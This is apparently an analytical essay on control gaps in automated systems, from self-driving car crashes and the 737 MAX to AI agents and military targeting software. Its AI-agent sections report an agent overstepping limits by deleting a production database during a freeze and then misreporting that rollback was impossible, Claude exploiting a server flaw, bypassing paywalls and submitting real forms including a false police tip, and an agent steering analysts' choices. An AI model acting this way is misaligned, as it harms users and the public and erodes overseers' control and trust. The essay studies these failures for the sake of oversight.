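By 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software had identified an imminent collision and could no longer steer round her. It then withheld braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay, called "action suppression", because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. After that second, the maximum braking the system allowed could not prevent the collision. In that situation, the system was designed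 to slow the car gradually and sound a warning, rather than brake hard to reduce the severity of the impact. The warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures suggests that braking at the start of that second, within the software's limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to the low thirties. Most of the available time had already passed while the software was failing to predict her path.

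The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. It switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are a best case. But in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in the United Kingdom, the system also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or greatly reduced the impact speed.

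The operator could have prevented the crash too. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to start responding and still prevent the crash. It judged that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause and that Uber's inadequate management of safety contributed.

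Uber had removed some of the safeguards against such a lapse. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the videos.

When tests resumed in December 2018, Uber had changed most of these things. The software now kept an object's previous positions when reclassifying it, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. Uber had removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even if this would only soften a collision. It had changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's system could stay on. Each car again carried two employees, and a camera system sounded a chime if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut the maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduced how much control the car needed.

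In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This shows that the changes addressed the known failure. It is weaker evidence of how the software would respond to other unusual pedestrians, because the engineers already knew what the woman would do.

### The Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, which General Motors (GM) owned. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then began to pull over with her pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet, or about six metres, Fortune (2024) reported. She survived with severe injuries.

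Pulling over after a minor collision is often sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The robotaxi had enough control over its movement to pull over or to stay where it was, and it should have stayed because a person was underneath it.

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's initially recognised the pedestrian. Exponent, the engineering consultancy Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the robotaxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, when the robotaxi then hit her, its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* attributes this to the software failing to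 detect where the woman was, misjudging which part of the robotaxi had hit her and being wrong about the robotaxi's own location.

A human driver who had just seen a person land in front of the car, and then lost sight of her, would have a strong reason not to move. The robotaxi had no driver who could get out and look, so its engineers had to provide any remedy in advance. They could have made the car stay still by default whenever it had hit something and lost track of a person nearby. This rule would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, but that is much less harmful than driving over someone. Uber had faced a similar trade-off when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

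In November 2023, Cruise filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, for software in 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the defect could make a car try to pull over after a collision when it should stay still, including when a pedestrian was low on the ground in its path.

In early communications with some regulators after the crash, Cruise said that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention the dragging, according to documents that Bloomberg News reviewed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise acknowledges that one of the department's stated reasons was the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. GM shut down the robotaxi operations during the safety investigation, and Cruise dismissed many of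 its leaders and cut its workforce by 24 per cent.

The evidence on this crash is less independent than the NTSB's evidence on the Tempe crash. The law firm Quinn Emanuel led the review that included Exponent's findings, and Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, draws on the same report. The technical findings are still fairly credible because they attribute the dragging to Cruise's own software, and the recall describes the same kind of error.

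### Waymo robotaxis and school buses

All 50 US states require vehicles to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, robotaxis operated by Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet, repeatedly drove past such buses. Many first stopped or slowed down, then drove on too early.

Waymo explained the fault to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software includes features that keep the cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features caused the problem only after Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The new version reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could now conclude that the car was impeding the bus or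 another priority vehicle, and would then move the car past the bus while children might be getting on or off.

The first event that Waymo traced to this fault occurred on 22 September, soon after the wider release. The gap stopped being latent then, because passing the bus was illegal even though nobody was hurt. Waymo knew of 12 tickets and no collisions caused by the fault.

The failure was limited to how the cars handled stopped school buses. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that independent analyses support this. But a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 vehicles covered by the recall had the defect, whereas a human driver who misunderstands the rule affects only the car they are driving.

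Shared software can also make faults quick to repair. Waymo updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over waiting for a school bus. It filed the formal recall on 10 December.

The violations continued, and by 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19, including one in which a car drove past while a student was still in the road. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025) reports that Waymo had received a 20th ticket by 1 December. By mid-January 2026 the district's count had reached 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

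The district had asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, at least until the company could guarantee that its cars would comply. The district says Waymo refused. A pause would have kept the cars away from most of the situations they were handling badly, though it would not have made the software more responsive, and Waymo would have had to give up some morning and afternoon trips.

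A violation in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different immediate cause. The account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is preliminary. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus picking up students. Its software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, one of them behind the Waymo car.

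Those other vehicles show that human drivers break the rule too. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board considered how often they do. That comparison helps estimate the risk, but a careful and competent driver would have waited, and Waymo's car had stopped before it received the wrong answer.

The recalled fault also does not clearly explain the incident that first drew the regulator's attention. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that approached a bus from a side street, stopped, and then drove round the front of it and past the extended stop arm. According to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*, Waymo said that the lights and stop sign were not visible from the car's angle of approach. If so, the car may have lacked the information it needed, although it did stop beside the bus first.

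On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo had updated the whole fleet. The investigation covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and that its cars had received no tickets since March 2026.

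That is encouraging, but tickets are an imperfect measure of how often the cars break the rule. The first event in Waymo's recall report did not lead to a ticket. Schools also close for the summer, so part of the period since March provides little evidence. NHTSA has not yet established why the violations continued after the update.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, and killed all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s, and in both an automatic function had repeatedly pushed the nose down.

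On the Boeing 737 MAX, the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) adjusted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when the angle of attack became too high. The angle of attack is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and a wing loses lift if it is too steep. Albright (2019), a case study written for pilots, explains that the MAX's larger engines would have made it unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing used MCAS to counter this without applying for a new type certificate or requiring more pilot training.

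MCAS should have responded to the aircraft's real angle of attack, but it relied on the reading of a single sensor and did not check it against the aircraft's second sensor. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor it used read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was in no danger of stalling. AVweb's *Lion Air* attributes the false reading to a calibration error that maintenance staff had not detected. MCAS had the same weakness as the lift door with its beam of light, but its errors were more dangerous because it could move an airliner's tail.

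MCAS should also have taken the pilots' repeated corrections into account. It stopped when they used their switches to raise the nose, but started again about five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. These corrections were strong evidence that something was wrong, but the software had no means of using it.

Pilots could stop MCAS by switching off the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. A different Lion Air crew did this when the aircraft had the same problem on its previous flight, and they landed safely. But the crew of flight 610 had to diagnose an unfamiliar problem while dealing with several other warnings. According to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019), the Indonesian investigators found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly if the system malfunctioned.

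The switches were not always enough. The Ethiopian crew used them to turn the motor off, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the stabiliser by hand. They turned the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

Boeing had relied on the pilots to correct a malfunction. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), assumed they would respond within three seconds. The Lion Air pilots took longer, and the Indonesian investigators concluded that Boeing's assumptions about the crew's response were incorrect given the repeated activations.

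Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) explains that the investigators' final report lists nine contributing factors rather than one decisive cause. Each factor, including reliance on a single sensor, made the accident more likely or its consequences worse.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020 after Boeing redesigned MCAS. The new version compares both sensors and does not activate if their readings differ too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train for these failures in a simulator.

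With only two sensors, the software cannot determine which one is wrong when they disagree. The redesign makes MCAS inactive when the information is unreliable, and the pilots fly without it. Boeing therefore closed much of the gap by limiting what MCAS can do, as well as by improving the information it uses.

### Sorting the failures

A machine can fail in receptivity, by not detecting a reason, or in reactivity, by not acting on it. It can also fail by depending on people to make up for its limits without giving them the time, information or support they need. One way to sort the cases is by which single repair would have prevented the harm.

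The Cruise crash was mainly a failure of receptivity. If the software had detected that the woman was under the car, it would presumably have stayed still, because its design included an emergency stop. This classification is open to doubt, however, because the software had tracked her as a pedestrian until shortly before the impact and had registered a collision. Those two facts were reason enough to stay still, and on this view the software failed to act on them.

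All three kinds of failure contributed to the Tempe crash, but not equally. Either a correct prediction of the woman's path or an attentive operator would have prevented it. The one-second delay, a failure of reactivity, made the crash worse, but removing it alone would not have prevented the crash because the software recognised the danger too late to stop within its braking limits. We can classify the crash as a failure of receptivity if we ask why the car did not brake, or as a failure of the arrangement if we ask why nobody corrected it.

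Waymo's recalled fault looks most like a failure of reactivity. The cars stopped for the buses, which suggests that they had recognised the reason to stop, and then moved because of a less important consideration. But the fault also involved a misjudgement, because the software wrongly concluded that the car was in the way. Correcting either that judgement or the priorities would have prevented the violations. The other incidents do not all fit the same category. In Atlanta, the car may not have been able to see the signals. In Austin on 12 January, the remote worker made the immediate error. NHTSA's investigation may find further causes.

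The 737 MAX is the clearest failure of the arrangement between machine and operator. Boeing's design depended on pilots to recognise and correct the effects of a sensor failure, although many knew little or nothing about MCAS. MCAS also failed in receptivity, since it could not distinguish a steep climb from a faulty sensor, and an accurate reading would have prevented both crashes. The arrangement was arguably the main failure, however, because Boeing had treated the pilots as the protection against this kind of error.

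The categories also depend on what we count as part of the system. If we treat a machine and its operators as one system, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do with semi-autonomous machines, the third category largely disappears, because the operators' failures become failures of the whole system to recognise reasons or act on them. Uber's system was supposed to detect pedestrians partly through its employee's eyes. The remote worker's "No" was likewise a failure of receptivity in Waymo's system, even though the car's software had sent the right question.

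## How have shortfalls arisen in AI agents and targeting software?

An AI agent is a program that pursues goals by acting rather than only answering questions. What it can do depends on the permissions and tools that people give it. With a password it can read a mailbox, and with the right to edit a folder it can delete everything in it. Its owner can give it more permissions and tools in seconds without changing its underlying model.

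In early 2026, Chris Boyd, a software engineer, set up an open-source assistant called OpenClaw to email him a news digest at 5:30 each morning. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), he then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. The new permission gave OpenClaw more causal control but did not make it any better at responding to reasons against sending a message.

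A change in settings can open a control gap. The same model might have no gap when it can only read one folder and a serious gap when it can delete a company's records, so an assessment of the model alone would miss the difference.

Owners may also underestimate what a permission allows. O'Reilly's *Whistle-Blowing Models* discusses research in which Anthropic's models tried to contact the police when asked to do something that might be illegal. It argues that any model able to send an email or make a phone call can take unexpected actions, and that nobody can write rules for every situation. An owner who gives an agent an email tool to confirm dental appointments also makes it able to write to the police.

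### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Replit's platform lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for people who run software businesses, tried it in July 2025 and posted about it daily. Tom's Hardware reports that by the eighth day he was complaining of unrequested changes, overwritten code and invented data, though he still liked the agent's writing and its response to his ideas.

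On the ninth day, Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted a live company database. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent did this during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to live systems. Lemkin had also told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

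The freeze evidently left the agent with permission to delete the database. If Replit had withdrawn that permission, the command would have failed regardless of the agent's judgment. As it was, the freeze protected the database only if the agent complied with it.

It is hard to tell whether the agent failed to recognise the reason or recognised it and went ahead anyway. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent replied that it had run unauthorised commands and made a catastrophic error of judgement. Lemkin's question had just mentioned the freeze, so the replies are poor evidence of what influenced the agent when it deleted the data. Their acknowledgement of the freeze is at most weak evidence of a failure of reactivity.

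The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, was impossible. The Stack points out that a rollback would reverse database changes, according to Replit's own documentation. Lemkin eventually ignored the agent, ran the rollback and got his data back, according to the software blogger Vanlightly. He was relying on the agent both to do the work and to tell him what had gone wrong with it, and if he had believed it, he might have treated a recoverable mistake as a permanent loss.

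Most of what we know about the incident comes from Lemkin, and the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page still uses the word "reportedly" for the deletion. The basic facts seem secure, however, because Replit's chief executive apologised. The agent's motives, if it had any, are much less certain.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups a wider range of failures in the company's own agents into four categories: running commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

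Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that most of these cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. In one evaluation, a university's public analysis tool returned an error. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model found and exploited a weakness in the university's server to finish the calculation. In two other cases, a model obtained public data without paying the usual fee.

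Persistence often makes an agent useful. If a link is broken, a good assistant looks for the page elsewhere. But people set fees and security limits to restrict access, which gives the agent a reason to stop or ask. An agent that treats these restrictions and broken links alike, as obstacles to its task, resembles the delivery robot that put a woman who was using a wheelchair in the same category as a bollard.

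These cases also show that a list of permissions can understate an agent's reach. Anthropic had given the model access to the web, but nobody had given it permission to run commands on the university's server. It could do so because the server had a flaw that the model was skilled enough to exploit. A more capable model may therefore gain reach even if its owner never changes its settings.

Some of the form submissions had a different cause. Search Engine Journal describes a test in which Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to stop before submitting a form. The model submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. This looks like a mistake about how the website worked, since the model might well have stopped if it had known which click was final. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after the practice copy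 failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

The US State Department has confirmed that an Anthropic model submitted 19 visa applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026, according to PJ Media's opinion article *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026). The department processed none of them. Anthropic's public report did not name the agencies, so it is unclear whether the practice-form case was one of these.

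The lack of names makes the incidents harder for outsiders to judge, and headlines can make them sound worse. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data* is about Claude getting past a paywall in Georgia for a statistics project. Anthropic says the model collected total vote counts and did not touch the voter registration system or any individual's records. Claude was not authorised to bypass the fee, but the privacy risk was much smaller than the title suggests.

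### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The most troubling submission took place on 18 July 2026. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. The model wrote in the page's form that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page had not described a suspect. It left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

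Anthropic instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A person with the same instructions would presumably have known not to invent evidence about a murder. The ban on destructive submissions arguably covered the false tip, but Claude would first have had to recognise that a false tip could be destructive.

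Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for its task and was not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the failure was mainly one of receptivity, because the model did not respond to the fact that the site was real or to what a false statement could mean for the investigators and the victim's family. Whether Claude intended to deceive matters for blame, but the police would have received the same false statement either way.

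The tip never reached the investigators because the website marked it as spam. Officials have not explained why. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so quicker reporting alone would have shortened it by at most nine days.

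The false tip went undiscovered for more than two months, partly because of the order in which Anthropic searched its records. The company began reviewing transcripts in July, starting with cybersecurity tests, where it had already found more serious incidents. In three of those, Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic only later extended the search to less severe behaviour in other tests, an order that makes sense if reviewers have limited time.

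The control gap stopped being latent when Claude submitted the tip, but neither the company nor the police knew that anything had happened. A false entry on a website can look just like a genuine one, whereas a car crash usually has a victim or witness who can report it. The absence of complaints is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior for a software agent than for a car.

Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. This is plausible for the tip and the visa applications, and the Philadelphia police found no sign that the model had entered their systems. But the outcome depended partly on a spam filter that Anthropic did not control. Letting a model send invented statements to the police risked more harm than it caused on this occasion.

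According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. It has also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and is changing how it trains its models to try to improve how Claude responds when it meets a restriction. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the US government now requires AI companies to notify the parties affected by such incidents. PJ Media notes that the government's statement did not specify a penalty for failing to do so.

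### When every step looks reasonable

Each of these incidents involved a specific action that the agent should not have taken. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of failure that is harder to pinpoint. In its example, the head of a research group has an AI secretary that handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting replies, arranging meetings and declining requests.

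The AI secretary has a good reason each time it declines a meeting. The slot is taken, the person is unfamiliar or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary. By the end of the week, the secretary has turned away a disproportionate number of students who wanted supervision. The professor might have approved each refusal on its own, but she cares about mentoring and would reject the overall pattern if she saw it.

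Suppose 10 students and 30 other people ask for meetings in a week, and the secretary declines 7 of the students and 6 of the others. It has declined 70 per cent of the students but only 20 per cent of everyone else. The professor could easily miss this difference, because declining 13 of 40 requests, or about a third, seems normal for someone busy. A rule that gives each slot to whoever asks first could produce this result without mentioning students.

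Baum and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing proximal reasons, which bear closely on a particular action, from distal reasons, such as long-term plans, values and the duties of a role. They take the distinction from Giulio Mecacci and Filippo Santoni de Sio, who apply it to cars. A self-driving car might brake and merge correctly throughout a journey while ignoring its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. The secretary likewise responds to the state of the diary but not to the professor's commitment to her students.

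Some of the refusals may not be defensible. It may be reasonable to decline the first student's request, but by the time the seventh student writes, the previous six refusals are a reason to find a slot. The refusals are all defensible only if we judge each one separately, as the secretary does. Its mistake may therefore be a failure to recognise a reason that depends on its own past actions.

In a similar second example, the secretary forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people, each of whom has a good reason to see it. After half a dozen exchanges, the manuscript has circulated more widely than the professor's duty of confidentiality allows. If the secretary kept no count of earlier recipients, it could not tell when another copy would breach that duty.

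Copying the professor's habits would not necessarily solve the problem. If she often neglects her students and the secretary learns to do the same, it will respond to the considerations that motivate her but not to her duties as a supervisor. Baum and colleagues, following Veluwenkamp, hold that a system should track the reasons that count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the person it serves.

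Checking every message would prevent much of the harm, but the professor would then do most of the work she wanted to delegate. Reviewing the overall pattern takes less time, but by then the students may already have missed the help they needed. Baum and colleagues therefore want her to set out her commitments before the agent starts work.

They describe the task as closing a "control-gap", but by the risk standard, not every unfair week at the office would count as one. Waiting a few days for a routine meeting does a student little harm, but going without supervision for the last month before a thesis is due may be a serious wrong. The example is invented, so it shows how such a gap could arise but not how common it is in real agents.

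### The strike on a school in Minab

Targeting software can also handle many decisions quickly, with far more serious consequences. Maven is an AI-enabled targeting system that Palantir supplies to the US military. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

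The cause is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

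Without those findings, we cannot say whether the software proposed the school as a target, helped to assess it or had no significant part in the strike. The explanations in the press would also imply different failures. If the software relied on old information about the site, its output might not have depended on the most important fact about the target, that the building was a school. If people ignored a warning, they had the information but did not act on it.

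There could have been a control gap even if Palantir is right that its software worked properly. A program can process data as its specification requires while the data is out of date, and someone else may have been responsible for updating it. If we treat the software, the intelligence records and the people using them as one system, that system should not have attacked a school, whichever part failed.

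### Does a human decision show that control was adequate?

If a person approved the strike, we would still need to know whether they could have recognised the school and stopped the attack. A person also made a decision in the Waymo case, but that remote worker gave the car the wrong answer about a school bus, and the car drove past the children.

The pace of the strikes raises a concern about how much checking was possible, but the total alone is not enough to judge whether the checks were adequate. Although a thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds on average, reviewers may have had longer for each decision, because many people may have worked at once and some may have examined targets days earlier. If 50 officers had shared the work equally over the 24 hours, each would have had 20 targets and an average of 72 minutes for each one.

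An experiment by Anthropic gives a better reason not to rely simply on a person having made the choice. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*, a Russian-language article, describes how 50 professional data analysts worked with an AI agent to advise a fictional farming cooperative. They had to choose four times between two reasonable methods, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. A coin toss secretly determined which method the agent would favour, and the researchers forbade the agent to mislead anyone.

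The analysts chose the agent's preferred method 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent without its influence. When the agent disagreed with a view an analyst had already expressed, the analyst switched in 60 per cent of cases. Afterwards, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments when explaining their choices, but only 15 per cent mentioned their source. Although the analysts formally made every decision, the coin toss that set the agent's preference largely determined their choices.

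The experiment does not show that people will approve a disastrous strike because software recommends it. The analysts were choosing between two reasonable ways to measure a harvest, so they lost little by agreeing with the agent. A military officer who saw clear evidence of a school would have a much stronger reason to disagree. The researchers had also strengthened the agent's preferences. Analysts who worked with it finished faster and made fewer serious errors.

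It would help investigators of the Minab strike to know what the people who approved it could see, whether any warning reached them, and how often they had rejected other proposed targets. Investigators could also give officers comparable cases, some where the site was a school and some where it was not, and see whether their decisions changed. If the officers approved both kinds at similar rates, their approval would have provided little protection for the children.

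## How can a shortfall be found before it causes harm?

A system with a control gap can go for years without an accident. The invented delivery fleet, with 0.146 expected injuries a year, would have a 48 per cent chance of injuring nobody in its first five years. Five years without an injury would therefore be little evidence that the robots were safe. To find the gap sooner, testers have to create the situations in which it would show, or look for warning signs that occur more often than injuries.

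### Changing one fact at a time

A paired test puts a system through the same situation twice, with one fact changed. The system's behaviour should change if that fact is morally relevant and stay the same if it isn't. Paired tests apply the tracking condition directly.

For the delivery robot, testers could start each run with the robot waiting on a kerb ramp and compare these pairs:

| First run | Second run | What the robot should do |
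|---|---|---|
| A wheelchair user approaches the ramp | A bollard stands in the same place | Clear the ramp in the first run only |
| She heads for the ramp | She passes by on the pavement | Clear the ramp in the first run only |
| Her chair has a steel frame | Her chair has a carbon frame | Clear the ramp both times |
| The street is dry | It is raining | Clear the ramp both times |

The test includes a bollard because a robot that reversed whenever anything came near would get a perfect score if tested only with wheelchair users, and might then back into people for no reason. The test uses two wheelchair frames to catch the opposite mistake. A robot that had learned to look for shiny metal would pass the first pair but leave a woman in a carbon-framed chair in the road, just as the classifier that relied on snow would have mislabelled a husky.

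Testers have to decide in advance which part of the behaviour should stay the same. Rain makes the ground slippery, so the robot may be right to slow down, but the woman still needs the ramp just as much. Testers also have to repeat each run, because a system with some randomness can behave differently even when nothing has changed. Language models, for example, can give different answers to the same question.

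A failed pair can reveal more about the cause than an accident would. If the robot's logs show that it mistook the carbon-framed chair for a fixed obstacle, the engineers need to improve its recognition. If it identified both chairs correctly but moved for only one of them, the fault is in how it acts on what it recognises.

### How many trials are enough?

One successful run proves little, because even the original robot cleared the ramp 98 per cent of the time. Its 2 per cent failure rate is above the maximum of about 0.7 per cent that the fleet's risk limit allows.

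Suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers want enough runs that a robot exactly at the limit would have no more than a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all by luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

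*n* ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the robot, 3 ÷ 0.00685 is about 438, so the testers need roughly 440 runs without a failure. If the robot fails once, they need about 690 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

A robot that is only slightly better than the limit will probably fail the test. One that blocks the ramp in 0.5 per cent of encounters is acceptable, but it has only about an 11 per cent chance of completing 440 runs without a failure. Even a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has only a 64 per cent chance of passing. A company that wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore has to build a much better robot or pay for a longer test.

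The calculation also assumes that the runs resemble the encounters the robot will have on the street. If all 440 take place in a dry yard with the same volunteer in the same chair, the result applies only to that yard, volunteer and chair. Testing rain separately would take another 440 runs. Five conditions that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and testing every one to the same standard would take about 14,000 runs. Simulation makes that many runs practical, but an engineer who overlooked wheelchairs when writing the robot's software may also overlook them when building the simulator.

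### What crash statistics can show

The same reasoning once made it seem almost impossible to prove self-driving cars safe by driving them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, asked how many miles it would take. Human drivers in the United States were then involved in about one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a single death, according to the researchers' RAND report, quoted in Smith (2018), *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*. The rule of three gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Fortune (2016) reported that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

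By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. This is almost the distance in the RAND calculation, but that distance was for a fleet with no deaths. One death would raise it to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately.

Less severe crashes are more common, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death. It counts 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians, compared with the 93 it would have expected from human drivers.

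To make the comparison fair, the company takes human crash rates from police records in the areas where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It raises the human figure for injury crashes because people don't report about a third of them to the police. It counts every injury crash in which its car hit something or was hit in traffic, whoever was at fault. It cannot adjust for the time of day because the human mileage figures are annual averages.

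An independent study supports the general result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 and described its findings in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read the companies' crash reports and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same areas. The rate was only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco and was 4 per cent higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small.

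Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that some critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with the average human-driven car, which may be old, because this mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's partial answer is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, so newer cars alone do not seem to explain the result.

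These figures are good evidence that the cars are safer overall than the average driver, but poor evidence about reasons that seldom arise. Suppose one in 100 of the pedestrians whom human drivers injure uses a wheelchair. Over the distance Waymo's cars have driven, we would then expect human drivers to injure about one wheelchair user. A fleet exactly as dangerous to wheelchair users as human drivers would injure none about 39 per cent of the time, so a record with no such injuries would be almost no evidence of how dangerous the cars are to them.

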